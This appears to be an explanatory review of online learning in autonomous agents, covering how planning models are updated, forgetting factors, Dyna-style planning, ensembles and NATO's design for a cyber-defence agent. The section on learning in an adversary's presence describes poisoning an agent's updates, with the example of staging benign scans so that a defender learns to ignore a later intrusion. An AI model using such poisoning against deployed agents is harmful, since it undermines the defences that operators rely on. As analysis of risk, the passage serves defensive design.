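# Online learning in autonomous agents: how planning models are updated in operation, and the risks when an adversary is present

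## What does it mean for an agent to learn while it operates?

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that observes its surroundings, chooses actions in pursuit of a goal and carries them out without a person approving each step. Examples include delivery robots and software that defends a computer network on its own. Many agents have a planning model, which predicts the probable results of each action, and a planner, which uses those predictions to compare possible actions and choose one. Online learning means updating the planning model with observations that arrive while the agent is operating. The agent may then act differently in a situation it has met before.

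Engineers want agents to learn while they operate because they cannot foresee everything an agent will meet. Hardware wears, networks gain machines, and opponents change their methods. But this learning changes the agent after it has passed its tests, and anyone who can influence what it observes can influence what it learns.

### The agent loop

In *FOE-Dreamer*, Du and Kiekintveld (2026) trained a program to protect an emulated company network of eight machines against a scripted intruder. Every five seconds the program observes how many new security alerts each machine has raised, whether the machine is up, and whether anything has touched a decoy. It never observes whether the intruder controls a given machine, which is the fact it most needs. An administrator's routine health check produces a port scan (a probe for open network services) that looks just like an intruder's reconnaissance.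 The program therefore has to infer the network's probable condition from its recent observations, and this inference is its state estimate.

The planning model uses the state estimate to predict what would follow from each available action. The program can isolate a machine, reboot it, increase its logging, plant a decoy or wait. Isolating a public web server early, for example, would stop the attack but also disconnect the server's users. The planner compares these predictions and chooses an action. Du and Kiekintveld's program does most of this comparison in advance, by training on sequences of events that its own model generates. It stores the result as a policy, a rule that maps a state estimate directly to an action.

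The action changes the network. The program then receives feedback, which consists of the next observation and a score that penalises both the intruder's progress and disruption to users. It records each step as a transition, made up of the state, the action and the state that followed. During the update, the program refits its model to the transitions it has collected, then uses the altered model for later predictions.

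### Frozen models, retraining and online updates

An agent that has stopped learning still does everything in the loop except the update. Its model is frozen, meaning that its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, no longer change after release. It still reads new observations and produces new actions, and it can look very adaptable while doing so. Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, built defenders that handle varying numbers of machines without retraining, and tested them in a virtualised network with varying layouts. The trained agents were more efficient overall than a hand-written rule and came closest to human operators. They are flexible because of how the policy represents a network, which allows it to take a bigger network as input without being changed.

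One way to tell a frozen agent from one that updates itself is to give the agent the same sequence of inputs before and after a week of work, with its short-term state reset. A frozen agent will respond the same way both times, apart from random variation, while one that has updated itself may respond differently.

Periodic retraining lies between freezing a model permanently and letting it learn while it operates. Engineers collect data from the field, train a new version offline, test it and release it. In *AI Autonomy*, Liu, Mazumder and colleagues (2022) contrast this practice with learning that the agent starts by itself, using the example of a robot that greets hotel guests. The robot sees a face it does not know, asks the man's name, takes some pictures and learns to recognise him as David so that it can greet him by name next time, all without an engineer. Liu and colleagues concede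 that a real hotel is harder, because the robot must work out whether the newcomer is a guest, a courier or a dog, and a wrong decision carries risk. Under periodic retraining, an engineer would handle the same pictures first and might notice that "David" had given a false name. Online learning is faster because it skips this check. By the same reasoning, an agent that retrains itself every night on the day's records without human review is also learning online, even though it follows a regular schedule.

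### Where the new knowledge goes

An update counts as learning only if it changes something the agent keeps. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019), a NATO research group's design for a cyber-defence agent, outlines several places where an agent might store what it has learned.

In the first sketch, the agent's knowledge is stored in the weights of a neural network. The network takes in the agent's latest actions and observations and outputs a value for each action the agent could take next. In a toy example with three possible actions, the values are 0.07, 0.023 and 0.79, so the agent takes the third. The agent learns by adjusting the weights, but nobody can identify a single weight that stores a particular event, such as an intrusion.

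Agent memory works differently because the agent stores records and looks them up later. Kott and colleagues describe an agent that stores its experience as episodes. Each episode is a sequence of actions and observations, with a number rating the final state. Suppose the agent has just taken actions 13 and 76 and wants an outcome worth at least 0.75. It finds an old episode that began with the same two actions, continued with 6 and 52, and ended at 0.83, so it plans to take actions 6 and 52 next. Adding one record can change what such an agent does without retraining. Agents built on language models often keep this kind of memory as written notes.

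An agent can also store knowledge as skills, which are procedures ready to run. An appendix to the NATO design describes a system that deceives malware. Its planner picks from a library of playbooks, each with a goal, conditions that must hold before it applies, and executable steps. Operators can add and modify playbooks. People supplied the prototype's only playbook, which planted false saved passwords for malware to find. An agent that wrote playbooks from its own experience would be learning skills.

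Where an agent stores what it learns determines how hard a mistake is to find and undo. A person can read an episode or a playbook and delete it, but reversing a change to the weights usually means restoring a saved copy. An agent whose neural network is frozen can still change its behaviour if it keeps writing to a memory that it consults before acting.

### NATO's design for a cyber-defence agent

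The NATO design is the fullest published account of how these parts might fit together under attack. Scientists from 11 countries worked on it between 2016 and 2019, according to *When Autonomous Intelligent Goodware will Fight Autonomous Intelligent Malware* (Théron and Kott, 2019). The scientists assumed a single military platform, such as a vehicle or a drone, with several computers on board and enemy malware already inside at least one of them. The agent's job is to find and defeat that malware, and it isn't responsible for keeping malware out.

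Kott and colleagues give the agent five functions and show them in use in one of their scenarios. In it, malware from infected maintenance equipment has entered the computer that manages a vehicle and starts probing for the battle management system.

- Sensing and world state identification collects logs, network traffic and integrity checks and compares them with stored patterns of healthy and degraded operation. Here it registers an unusual connection between the two systems and marks both as possibly compromised.
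- Planning and action selection draws up possible responses and chooses among them in the light of the agent's goals.
- Collaboration and negotiation exchanges warnings and requests with other agents, a command centre or a human operator, when a channel exists.
- Action execution carries out the chosen steps, checks whether each one ran and had the intended effect, and adjusts the plan if not.
- Learning uses the agent's experience to improve the other four.

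Planning depends on two operations. One takes a state and lists the actions that are feasible in it. The other takes a state and an action and returns the states that might follow, possibly with probabilities. The planner applies them in turn to build a tree of possible futures, which it must prune because the number of branches can grow very quickly. Kott and colleagues give the example of a vehicle in combat that has an altered system file and an unexplained radio transmission. The agent could do nothing, shut down one radio or shut down the whole computer system, and the second operation predicts that shutting down the radio may cause a weapon system to malfunction.

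That second operation is the planning model. In the design it draws on a component named "world dynamics", which holds learned patterns of how one state leads to another, each with an estimate of confidence. (What Kott and colleagues call the "world model" is closer to an inventory: the configuration of the agent, the defended system and the known threats, in good order and in bad.)

Learning affects planning through this store. The agent acts on what it knows, then records its actions and what it observed afterward. The learning function uses this experience to work out desirable changes, and a second step merges them with the existing knowledge. Suppose the agent shuts down the radio several times and the weapon system keeps working. The agent's confidence in the pattern linking the two would fall, the planner would expect less harm from shutting down the radio, and next time it might choose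 that action more readily. Kott and colleagues allow for technicians to update the planner's prediction function when the vehicle comes in for overhaul, or for the learning component to update it continuously.

They are less sure that an agent could learn a good planning model. In their chapter on learning, they judge it extremely unlikely that anyone could build a sufficiently complete model of how a computer network responds to actions, and they suggest model-free methods, which learn the value of an action directly without predicting its consequences. Their design thus allows for a learned planning model, but they don't show that an agent could learn an adequate one. Du and Kiekintveld's experiment provides some evidence that it could. After three days of training, their model-based defender incurred roughly half the loss of two model-free rivals given the same computing resources, though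 the test involved eight machines and only two scripted types of attacker.

The architects' first reason for putting these functions on board is that the vehicle may lose contact with headquarters. An enemy may jam the link, or the crew may keep radio silence to avoid detection, and sensors then can't report to a central team of analysts as they usually do. Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent*, adds that sophisticated malware may degrade or forge the link as one of its first actions. The crew of a vehicle will rarely have the skill or time to take over, and an unmanned vehicle has no crew.

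These reasons support deciding locally more strongly than learning locally, since an agent that doesn't learn can also decide without a radio. The separate argument for learning is that enemy malware and its methods change too quickly for preloaded knowledge to keep up. *Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense* (Kott, 2018) extends this argument to the whole battlefield, where devices from many makers will behave in ways that no programmer anticipated, so agents must learn those behaviours during operations. The 2019 design still leaves open whether an agent should learn during a mission. In one mode, the agent does not learn during the mission and relies on preloaded databases. In another, it learns only to report on enemy malware, without changing its own behaviour. In the last, its knowledge, goals and policies all change in real time. The stated reason for offering this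 choice is limited computing power on board, but the first two modes also prevent the enemy from influencing the agent's behaviour until somebody has looked at the data.

All of this is a design, not a fielded system. Kott and colleagues wrote in 2019 that agents with such capabilities "remain unavailable", and their roadmap put adaptive learning in a second phase, after about two years of work on planning and execution. *Towards an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military Systems* (2018) had announced plans for a basic prototype by 2019, and the handbook *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber Defense Agent (AICA)* (2023) mentions an early prototype called AICAproto21. Théron and Kott expected no daily military use for 10 to 15 years, which would mean 2029 at the earliest.

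Later work has not made that forecast out of date. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) still describes defence-funded research in terms of "generation-after-next concepts", and the methods in *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026), which British government bodies funded, run on abstract simulations of networks. The field has also spread beyond the NATO pattern, and *COHORT* (2026) lists scripted defenders, planners that reason over a maintained model of the network, agents trained by trial and error, and agents built on language models. Du and Kiekintveld, who moved training from the simulator to real software, state that their "operational network" has no real users or attackers.

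### Learning in an adversary's presence

When an agent has to learn from its surroundings, an adversary can influence what it learns by changing those surroundings. Kott wrote in 2018 that the agent has to learn in real time from a handful of observations, some of them mistaken and some deliberately deceptive. He judged this beyond the AI of the time. The small number of observations matters as much as the deception, because a false example does more damage in a set of ten than in a set of ten million.

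In the NATO design, incoming data first pass through a cleaning stage that standardizes their format, cross-checks them and removes duplicates, partly because an adversary may try to inject malicious or garbage data. This stage should catch malformed records, but an accurate record of a staged event would be much harder to detect. Malware on the same computer may also intercept the system calls the agent uses to read a sensor.

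In a team of agents, a compromised agent can also pass false lessons to its neighbours. Kott and colleagues propose that a command centre compare reports from several sources. This is sensible, but it needs the communications that their design assumes an enemy will cut. Their appendix on security ends by calling for new techniques of trusted learning. Du and Kiekintveld exclude attacks on the defender's learning, so we cannot tell from their results how the refitted model would perform against an intruder who knew about the refitting.

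Learning makes an agent harder to certify even when no adversary is present. Kott and colleagues observe that an agent that has gained new knowledge in training is a different agent from the one that began it, and needs new methods of validation. They are discussing training before deployment, but an agent that learns during a mission presents the same problem after every update, and there may be nobody able to run the tests.

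Drift is a gradual change in an agent's model or behaviour away from what its developers tested. Poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data a model learns from. An unsafe update is a change to an agent's parameters, memory or skills after which it may breach its safety limits by acting or failing to act.

The administrator's port scan shows how these can overlap. A defender that sees a harmless scan every morning may drift, slowly learning to disregard scans. An intruder who knows this could poison the defender's learning by staging harmless scans for a fortnight before a hostile one. The records in the agent's memory might look the same in both cases, and either update is unsafe if the defender then ignores an intrusion it was supposed to contain.

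## How do new observations change the agent's plans?

After a new observation, an agent updates its planning model, then plans with the updated model. Engineers can build each step in several ways, and their choices determine how quickly the agent responds to a real change and how easily a few odd observations mislead it.

For example, a delivery robot might choose between two routes for the same daily trip. Route A takes 10 minutes when clear and 40 when blocked, while route B always takes 18. If p is the chance of a block, the expected time on route A is 10(1 − p) + 40p, or 10 + 30p minutes. Route A is faster on average as long as p is below 8/30, or about 27%. The robot has to estimate p from its own trips, and this estimate is the part of its planning model that it updates.

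### Counting outcomes

The simplest planning model is a table of counts. Each time the agent takes an action in a given state, it adds one to the count for the state that follows. The predicted chance of an outcome is its count divided by the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state. After 2 blockages in 20 trips, the robot estimates p at 10% and expects A to take 13 minutes, so it chooses A.

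Then roadworks begin, and the robot finds A blocked on 5 of its next 10 trips. Over its full record, A has been blocked on 7 of 30 trips, so the robot expects A to take 17 minutes and still chooses it. A robot that used only its last 10 trips would estimate p at 50%, expect A to take 25 minutes, and switch to B.

The robot with the short memory is probably right. If the true chance of a block were still 10%, five or more blocks would occur in only about one of every 600 sets of ten trips. But the short memory is a disadvantage when nothing has changed, as the last row of this table shows. The last two rows assume that each trip is independent of the others.

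| | Full record | Last ten trips |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of a block after 30 trips | 23% | 50% |
| Expected time on A | 17 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Route chosen | A | B |
| Average trips before switching, if p jumps from 10% to 50% after trip 20 | about 15 | about 5 |
| Chance of wrongly preferring B after 30 trips, if p stays at 10% | 0.2% | 7% |

An agent can adapt quickly only by relying on few observations. Three blocks in ten trips are enough to divert the robot with the short memory, whether the cause is roadworks, bad luck or somebody's false reports. The robot that keeps the full record adapts slowly, and more slowly as the record grows. After 200 trips with 20 blocks, it would have to meet 46 blocks in a row before it gave up on A.

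### Letting old observations fade

Many control systems use a linear model, which multiplies each measured quantity by a coefficient and adds up the results. A linear model of travel time might have one coefficient for rainfall and another for traffic. Recursive least squares is a method that corrects the coefficients after every observation without going back through the old data. MathWorks' *Recursive Algorithms for Online Parameter Estimation*, the manual for a widely used engineering package, gives the rule as

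θ ← θ + K(y − ŷ)

Here θ is the list of coefficients, y is the observed outcome, ŷ is the prediction, and K is the gain, which sets how far each coefficient moves for a given error. Two further formulas supply the gain:

K = Pψ / (λ + ψᵀPψ)

P ← (P − KψᵀP) / λ

The list ψ contains the measured quantities, and the matrix P represents the agent's uncertainty about the coefficients. When the uncertainty is large, the agent makes large corrections. The rule finds the coefficients that minimise the weighted sum of squared errors, where an observation that is k steps old has weight λᵏ and the forgetting factor λ is between 0 and 1. With λ = 1, every observation counts equally, as in the full record of trips. With a smaller λ, older observations count less than recent ones, and the effective memory is about 1/(1 − λ) observations.

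A forgetting factor of 0.9 gives an effective memory of ten trips, but older trips still count: one from ten trips ago has about 35% of the weight of the newest. MathWorks also offers a sliding-window method that fits only the last N observations, and describes it as typically easier to tune when conditions change quickly and by large amounts.

On the two-route problem, the linear model has a single coefficient, p, and with λ = 0.9 its gain settles at 0.1. Each trip on A moves the estimate a tenth of the way toward 1 if the robot meets a block, or toward 0 if it doesn't. From a starting estimate of 10%, one block raises it to 19%. A second block in a row raises it to 27.1%, just enough to make the robot switch to B. With λ = 0.98, the robot would switch only after eleven blocks in a row.

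Engineers usually choose the slower setting. *Adaptive Control* (2024), a textbook, gives 0.95 to 0.99 as typical values of λ, and MathWorks gives 0.98 to 0.995, so the usual memory is between 20 and 200 observations. The textbook also warns that if the agent keeps forgetting while nothing informative happens, for example while a robot stands still, P grows by a factor of 1/λ at every step. With λ = 0.95, P grows about 170-fold in a hundred such steps, and the next informative measurement can then change the coefficients sharply.

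How much past data an agent should use depends on how much its environment is changing. In *Model Predictive HVAC Control with Online Occupancy Model* (2014), a heating controller learns when people are likely to be in. It failed to adapt when it kept its whole growing history, but when it forgot old observations quickly, irregular days affected it too much and its predictions stayed close to 50%. The best forgetting factor was 0.974, equivalent to a memory of about 38 observations, though according to the paper, the best value for past data may not suit future data.

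*Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation* (Wang, Goude and Yao, 2026) forecasts French electricity demand day by day through the Covid-19 pandemic. In hindsight, the best memory length changed from about 1,000 days before the first lockdown to 44 days during it and more than 3,000 days afterward.

They also derive an upper limit on how much worse a forecaster with memory h can do than the best set of changing coefficients. The limit has two main terms. The first is proportional to dT/h, where d is the number of coefficients and T is the number of forecasts. It shrinks as the memory grows because more observations average out the noise. The second is proportional to hM, where M is the total distance that the best coefficients move. It grows with the memory because old data make the forecast lag behind the changes. The two terms balance when h is proportional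 to √(dT/M), so the best memory is half as long if the coefficients move four times as far.

Nobody knows M in advance. Wang, Goude and Yao therefore run sixteen forecasters with different memories alongside the original uncorrected forecasts, and give more weight to whichever have done well so far. This cut the error over the whole period by about 35% compared with combining the uncorrected forecasts alone. The method reduces the need to guess the right memory, but after a sudden change the weights shift only after some errors have occurred.

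### Updating a neural network

A neural network can represent relationships that a linear model can't, such as how a tyre grips as it starts to slide. The drawback is that no formula gives the best parameters directly, so the agent improves them in small steps. It feeds a recorded state and action into the network, compares the predicted next state with the recorded one, and squares the error. It then calculates the gradient, which shows how the error would change if each parameter rose slightly, and moves every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error:

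w ← w − η × (gradient of the squared error)

Here, w is the parameters and η is the learning rate. If the robot estimated p using this rule with a learning rate of 0.05, each trip would move the estimate a tenth of the way toward the new outcome, as in recursive least squares with λ = 0.9. A high learning rate, like a low forgetting factor, makes the agent follow recent events closely.

A large network uses the same parameters in many situations, so a correction learned on ice can worsen its predictions for tarmac. A replay buffer reduces this problem by storing transitions, so that the agent can compute each gradient from a batch of them instead of from the newest one alone. In *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (2025), the buffer holds transitions from many episodes, or attempts at a task, and after each episode new transitions overwrite old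 ones chosen at random. The paper reports that this helped to stabilise training. Random overwriting also means that old transitions disappear gradually. If each episode replaced a tenth of the buffer, a given transition would have a 35% chance of surviving ten episodes.

Which observations are in the buffer probably affects a large model more than how heavily the old ones are weighted. In *Adaptive Benign Overfitting (ABO)* (2026), a model with far more coefficients than observations made almost the same errors with a forgetting factor of λ = 0.9 as with no forgetting. Such a model can fit old and new observations together, so changing their relative weight makes little difference.

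Computing time also limits online updates. According to *Adapting Neural Robot Dynamics on the Fly for Predictive Control* (2026), engineers have deployed few neural models of robot motion with online updates, because retraining them takes too much computation. The paper's four-rotor drone carries a network trained in advance and makes only a restricted kind of change to the network's parameters in flight.

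Ward, Etter and colleagues (2025), in *Zero to Autonomy in Real-Time*, describe a compromise for ground robots that needs less computation. They trained eight small networks in advance on drives over different surfaces, so that together the networks cover the main ways a vehicle can respond to its controls. In operation the networks stay fixed, and the robot uses recursive least squares to update only eight coefficients, which set how much each network contributes to the prediction. In a simulation of unfamiliar icy ground, the model started with all coefficients at zero and became accurate after about five seconds of driving, or about 50 observations. However, the robot can represent only the kinds of motion that some mixture of its eight networks can produce.

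### Planning again with the new model

Once its model has changed, the agent needs a way to adapt its behaviour. Model-predictive control does this at the next decision. The controller uses the model to simulate many sequences of actions over a short period ahead and picks the one predicted to best meet its objective. It executes only the first action or first few actions, observes the result and plans again, using any model updates made in the meantime. A robot that chooses its route this way takes B on the first trip after its estimate passes 27%.

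In Ward and colleagues' simulation, the controller tried 3,000 sequences at a time, each covering the next ten seconds. When the ground changed from pavement to ice during a drive, the controller with the updated model stayed on course and finished the mission. A controller whose model adapted by gradient steps on the same data stream reacted too slowly and hit obstacles.

The advantage was smaller on a real robot. Ward and colleagues laid a patch of turf on a local ice rink and had the robot drive around cardboard boxes across both surfaces. The updated model again predicted the robot's motion best, but the controller also kept the robot under control with a frozen model and with the slow-adapting one. Frequent replanning can make up for a moderately wrong model, because each new plan starts from where the robot actually is. The robot moved at moderate speed, and Ward and colleagues expect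 fast adaptation to matter more for faster vehicles. Claims about prediction error still call for caution, because a large improvement in prediction may bring little or no improvement in what the agent does.

In *AdaJEPA*, Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that plans from camera images in simulated tasks such as pushing a block to a target or steering through a maze. After each short burst of movement, the agent takes a single gradient step using only the five latest transitions, changing a few layers of the network, and then plans again. The update adds 0.01 to 0.03 seconds to each round of planning.

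In mazes with unfamiliar layouts, the frozen model reached the goal in 53% of episodes with one of the two planners tested. Updating the last layers of the network raised this to 66%, and updating the first layer of its predictor instead raised it to 79%. In a familiar maze with unchanged physics, the updates made almost no difference. The largest gain came when the model had little training data. After training on 1,000 recordings of a single block shape, the frozen model succeeded 28% of the time on that shape, and the updated model succeeded 61% of the time. A frozen model trained on sixteen times as many recordings reached 44%.

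These updates last only one episode, because each new episode starts from the original network. According to *Adapt for Planning, Not just Prediction* (2026), the agent also empties its buffer after each task, so it would be the same after a week of work as before. *JEPA-TTT* (2026) instead keeps the updates from one episode to the next. After 500 episodes, the agent's prediction error had fallen by 83% on average, and its planning had improved under all eight changes in physical conditions tested. Resetting the model throws away useful experience, but it also limits how long a bad update can affect the agent.

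### Retraining a policy on simulated experience

Planning afresh at every step takes a lot of computation. Dyna, a design that Richard Sutton introduced in 1990, spreads the work out by keeping a stored policy and improving it in the background with experience that the model generates. *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, sets out a simple version called Dyna-Q. For every state s and action a, the agent keeps a value Q(s, a), which estimates the total reward it will collect if it takes that action and behaves well afterward. *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods* divides each round into four steps:

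1. The agent takes an action, usually the one with the highest value, and observes the reward r and the next state s′.
2. It updates the value of that action: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]. The step size α sets how far the value moves, γ makes later rewards count for less, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state.
3. It records the reward and the next state in its model.
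4. It picks n state-action pairs that it has tried before, looks up what the model predicts for each, and applies the same formula as if those events had just happened.

The fourth step lets the agent learn from far fewer real observations. In the textbook's maze, an agent with no simulated steps needed about 25 episodes to find the best path, while one with 50 simulated steps for every real step needed only three. *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey from 1996, reports a larger maze in which Dyna needed 62,000 real steps, compared with 531,000 for ordinary Q-learning, which has no model. Dyna did about six times as much computation as Q-learning.

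*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the same repetition may reinforce a wrong value many times if the agent's model contains one incorrect transition. The textbook version is especially vulnerable to this because its model assumes a deterministic world and stores only the last outcome of each action. In the two-route problem, it would expect a trip of 40 minutes if the route was blocked last time and 10 minutes if it was clear. Keeping counts of outcomes would fix this but bring back the slow response of the full record.

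Behaviour also changes later under Dyna than under model-predictive control. Suppose the robot has a stored value of 13 minutes for route A, and its updated model now predicts 25. If each simulated trip returns the model's average and α is 0.1, each trip closes a tenth of the remaining gap between the stored value and 25. The stored value takes six simulated trips to pass route B's 18 minutes, and until then the robot keeps choosing A even though its model already predicts that B is faster.

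In a longer task, the correction must spread back through many states. In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Sutton let his agents learn a short path through a maze, then blocked it after 1,000 steps and opened a longer one. The Dyna-Q agents took about 800 steps to find the new path. They spent some of those steps discovering the opening and some revising the values. An earlier version of Dyna, which stored its policy separately from its values, earned almost no reward in the 2,000 steps after the change.

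Modern successors often replace the table of values with a neural network policy, and the agent may act without consulting its model. Du and Kiekintveld's network defender works largely this way. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) observes that such a policy can retain biases it learned from the model's simulated experience. Correcting the model doesn't correct the policy, which the agent has to retrain.

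In *Adaptive Online Planning for Continual Lifelong Learning*, Lu, Mordatch and Abbeel (2019) gave their agents a perfect model that changed the moment the world did, so they could test how the agents adapted their behaviour separately from how they learned the model. In one task, a simulated one-legged hopper had to match a target speed. When the policy could observe the target, TD3, a standard policy-learning method, earned an average reward of 0.40, compared with −0.28 for a model-predictive controller. When the target changed and the policy could not observe it, TD3 dropped to −2.42 while the controller stayed at −0.30. TD3 could train on simulated futures from the correct model, but it adapted too slowly and the hopper fell over. Lu and colleagues then combined the methods in an agent that used the policy as a starting point and planned further ahead when it was uncertain. This agent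 earned 0.48.

Engineers can shorten the delay by preparing the policy in advance for changing conditions. In *Continual Robot Policy Learning via Variational Neural Dynamics* (2026), a robot's policy trains under many learned versions of the robot's dynamics. In operation, it uses recent movements to identify a condition that has come up before and adjusts without refitting the model. A condition unlike any in its training would still require new learning.

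### Why the agent has to explore

An agent's choices affect what it observes, whereas an electricity forecaster learns tomorrow's demand whatever it predicted today. Once the robot has switched to B, it gets no more information about A. Its last ten trips on A still include five blockages, so its estimate for A stays at 25 minutes, and it may keep taking B for months after the roadworks have finished.

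Overestimates tend to correct themselves. If the robot thinks A is better than it is, it will drive down A and find out. The textbook shows how an underestimate can persist, using a maze in which a shortcut opens after 3,000 steps while the old path stays usable. The ordinary Dyna-Q agent never found the shortcut. Its model contained no such path, so the more it planned, the less likely it was to find one. It occasionally took random actions, but reaching the shortcut would have required many in a row.

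Sutton's remedy was a bonus for actions that the agent hasn't tried for a long time. When the agent simulates an action, it adds κ√τ to the reward, where τ is the number of steps since it last tried that action for real and κ sets the strength of the bonus. Of the three agents Sutton tested, only the one with this bonus found the shortcut. Before the shortcut opened, that agent earned slightly less than it could have because it kept testing actions that turned out to be worse. In a world that never changes, it would eventually fall behind an agent without the bonus.

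The delivery robot faces the same trade-off. It estimates that A is 7 minutes slower than B. If κ is one minute, the bonus outweighs this difference after 49 trips without A, and if κ is two minutes, after 13. Each test of A adds an expected 7 minutes if the robot's estimate is right. If the chance of a block has returned to 10%, every trip on B wastes 5 minutes. One clear trip on A would lower the ten-trip estimate to 40% at best, and the robot needs at least three clear trips before its estimate justifies returning to A.

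### Estimating what the model does not know

An agent could explore more efficiently, and act more carefully elsewhere, if it knew which of its predictions were unreliable. Predictions can be uncertain in two ways. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the world and remains however much data the agent collects. Even if the robot knew that p was exactly 50%, it couldn't tell whether tomorrow's trip would take 10 minutes or 40. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the agent's limited knowledge, and in a stable world more observations reduce it. After ten trips, five of them blocked, the standard error on the estimate of p is about 16 percentage points, so the expected time on A is 25 minutes with a standard error of about 5.

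Neural networks have no such simple formula, so engineers often estimate epistemic uncertainty with an ensemble, a group of models trained for the same task. The models start from different random parameters or learn from different samples of the data. Their predictions should be similar where data are plentiful and can differ more where data are thin. Engineers use the spread of these predictions as a measure of the agent's epistemic uncertainty.

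Suppose the robot trains five models, each on a random sample from its full record of 30 trips. Their predictions for A might range from 14 to 20 minutes, with some below B's 18 minutes and some above. The robot could infer from this spread that its preference for A rests on weak evidence. If the five models were trained on samples of the last ten trips instead, their predictions for A might range from 19 to 31 minutes. These predictions would vary more, but all of them would be longer than B's 18 minutes.

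A planner can avoid actions on which the models disagree, or seek them out to learn more. Lu and colleagues used an ensemble of value functions, which estimate the reward still to come from a given state, and combined the estimates into a value between their average and the highest. This makes the agent somewhat optimistic about states it doesn't know well and encourages it to visit them. They also had the agent plan as far ahead as it could whenever the spread of the estimates passed a set threshold.

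But a small spread doesn't prove that the predictions are right. Lu and colleagues report that the spread was not high when the world changed, presumably because all the value functions had learned from the same outdated experience and so still agreed. The difference that did rise was between the value the ensemble predicted for a state and the value produced by planning forward from that state. Their planner could make this comparison immediately because it had a perfect model. An agent that has to learn its model must first act and see its predictions fail.

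## Why did neural networks return as planning models?

Engineers were already using neural networks as planning models around 1990, but largely gave them up for simpler models before returning to them in the 2010s. They returned mainly because they wanted agents to plan in situations the simpler models couldn't represent, such as a robot's foot striking the ground or a scene viewed through a camera. But first they had to deal with an old weakness. A network trained on little data makes bad predictions, with no sign that they are bad.

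### Why simpler models took over

*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) lists early work with neural networks, including a 1990 learning controller for an industrial robot arm, a 1992 doctoral thesis on robot learning and a 1995 paper on model-predictive control. Aerospace engineers also tried neural controllers in aircraft. According to Chua and colleagues, Gaussian processes and similar statistical models then largely replaced neural networks as planning models.

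A Gaussian process predicts the result of an action from the recorded results of similar actions. It also gives a margin of error, which widens when nothing similar is on record. It can therefore learn from a handful of trials, and the planner can tell which predictions have little data behind them. Neural networks tended to fit small data sets too closely and then predict badly several steps ahead. That is a serious fault in a planning model, because the planner uses each prediction to make the next. If every step enlarged the existing error by 10%, the error would roughly triple over twelve steps. Even in 2016, researchers often found that linear models, refitted for each stage of a movement, could outperform networks.

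The simpler models all have limits, though. A table needs an entry for every state, but the number of possible 64-by-64-pixel colour images, with 32 brightness levels for each colour, has about 18,500 digits. A linear model is accurate only near the conditions it was fitted to. A Gaussian process usually assumes that a small change in the action produces a small change in the result, which is false when a small change determines whether a foot touches the ground. It also becomes slow to compute as the data and the number of measured quantities grow. A neural network can represent abrupt changes, and the time it takes to make a prediction does not depend on how much data it was trained on.

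So the better choice depended on how much data the agent had, and an agent that learns in operation starts with little data but eventually collects a lot.

### Ensembles for scarce data

Chua and colleagues addressed this problem with PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling). It uses an ensemble of five networks, each of which predicts a range for the next state instead of a single value, so the ensemble covers both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. To score a candidate sequence of actions, PETS makes 20 simulated copies of the current state and divides them among the networks. It moves each copy forward by drawing the next state at random from a network's predicted range, then averages the reward over the 20 copies. PETS uses these scores for model-predictive control and retrains the networks after each trial.

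Averaging helps because a planner looks for the plan with the highest predicted reward, and so tends to pick plans whose reward the model overestimates. Suppose a sound plan is worth 40 and a bad one 20, and five networks predict both values correctly, except that one predicts 100 for the bad plan. A planner using only that network would choose the bad plan. The average prediction for the bad plan across all five is 36, so a planner using the average chooses the sound plan. Averaging doesn't help when all five networks make the same mistake.

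On a simulated running robot called the half-cheetah, PETS needed an eighth as much data as Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) and 1/125 as much as Proximal Policy Optimization, both standard model-free methods. PETS matched the final performance of Proximal Policy Optimization within 100 trials on all four tasks in the study. Chua and colleagues also removed parts of PETS one at a time. A single network that predicted one value for the next state did worst overall. The full ensemble did best on every task except balancing a pole on a cart, where a Gaussian process did slightly better but took too much computation to run on the other three tasks.

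PETS was an early success, but later methods have beaten it. In *Practical Probabilistic Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning by Integrating Dropout Uncertainty* (2023), a successor earned nearly four times as much reward as PETS on a simulated walking task.

### Planning from camera images

PETS received the robot's positions and speeds directly. Many agents have only a camera, and predicting every pixel of every possible future would take too much computation. *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) introduced PlaNet, which predicts a compressed description instead. One network, the encoder, helps turn the 12,288 numbers in each image into a latent state of about 230 numbers. A second predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action, and a third predicts the reward. A fourth, the decoder, turns latent states back into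 images. It is used only in training, to make the latent state retain what was in the image.

For each decision, PlaNet tries 1,000 sequences of twelve actions, keeps the best 100, and draws the next 1,000 near those. After ten rounds, it acts and starts again with the next image.

The table compares PlaNet with D4PG, a strong model-free method that also learned from images, and with the same kind of planner that used the exact simulator instead of a learned model.

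| Simulated task | PlaNet, 1,000 episodes | D4PG, 100,000 episodes | Planner with the exact simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 951 | 968 | 994 |
| Running (cheetah) | 662 | 524 | 656 |
| Catching a ball in a cup | 930 | 980 | 993 |
| Spinning an object with a finger | 700 | 985 | 825 |

Across the six tasks in the study, PlaNet used about 200 times fewer episodes on average. The last column helps locate its errors. On the running task, the learned model did not measurably reduce performance, while on the spinning task PlaNet lost some performance through the model and more through the planning method. PlaNet also had to gather data by acting on its own plans. A version that learned only from random actions failed on three of the six tasks, presumably because random actions rarely lead to the states that matter.

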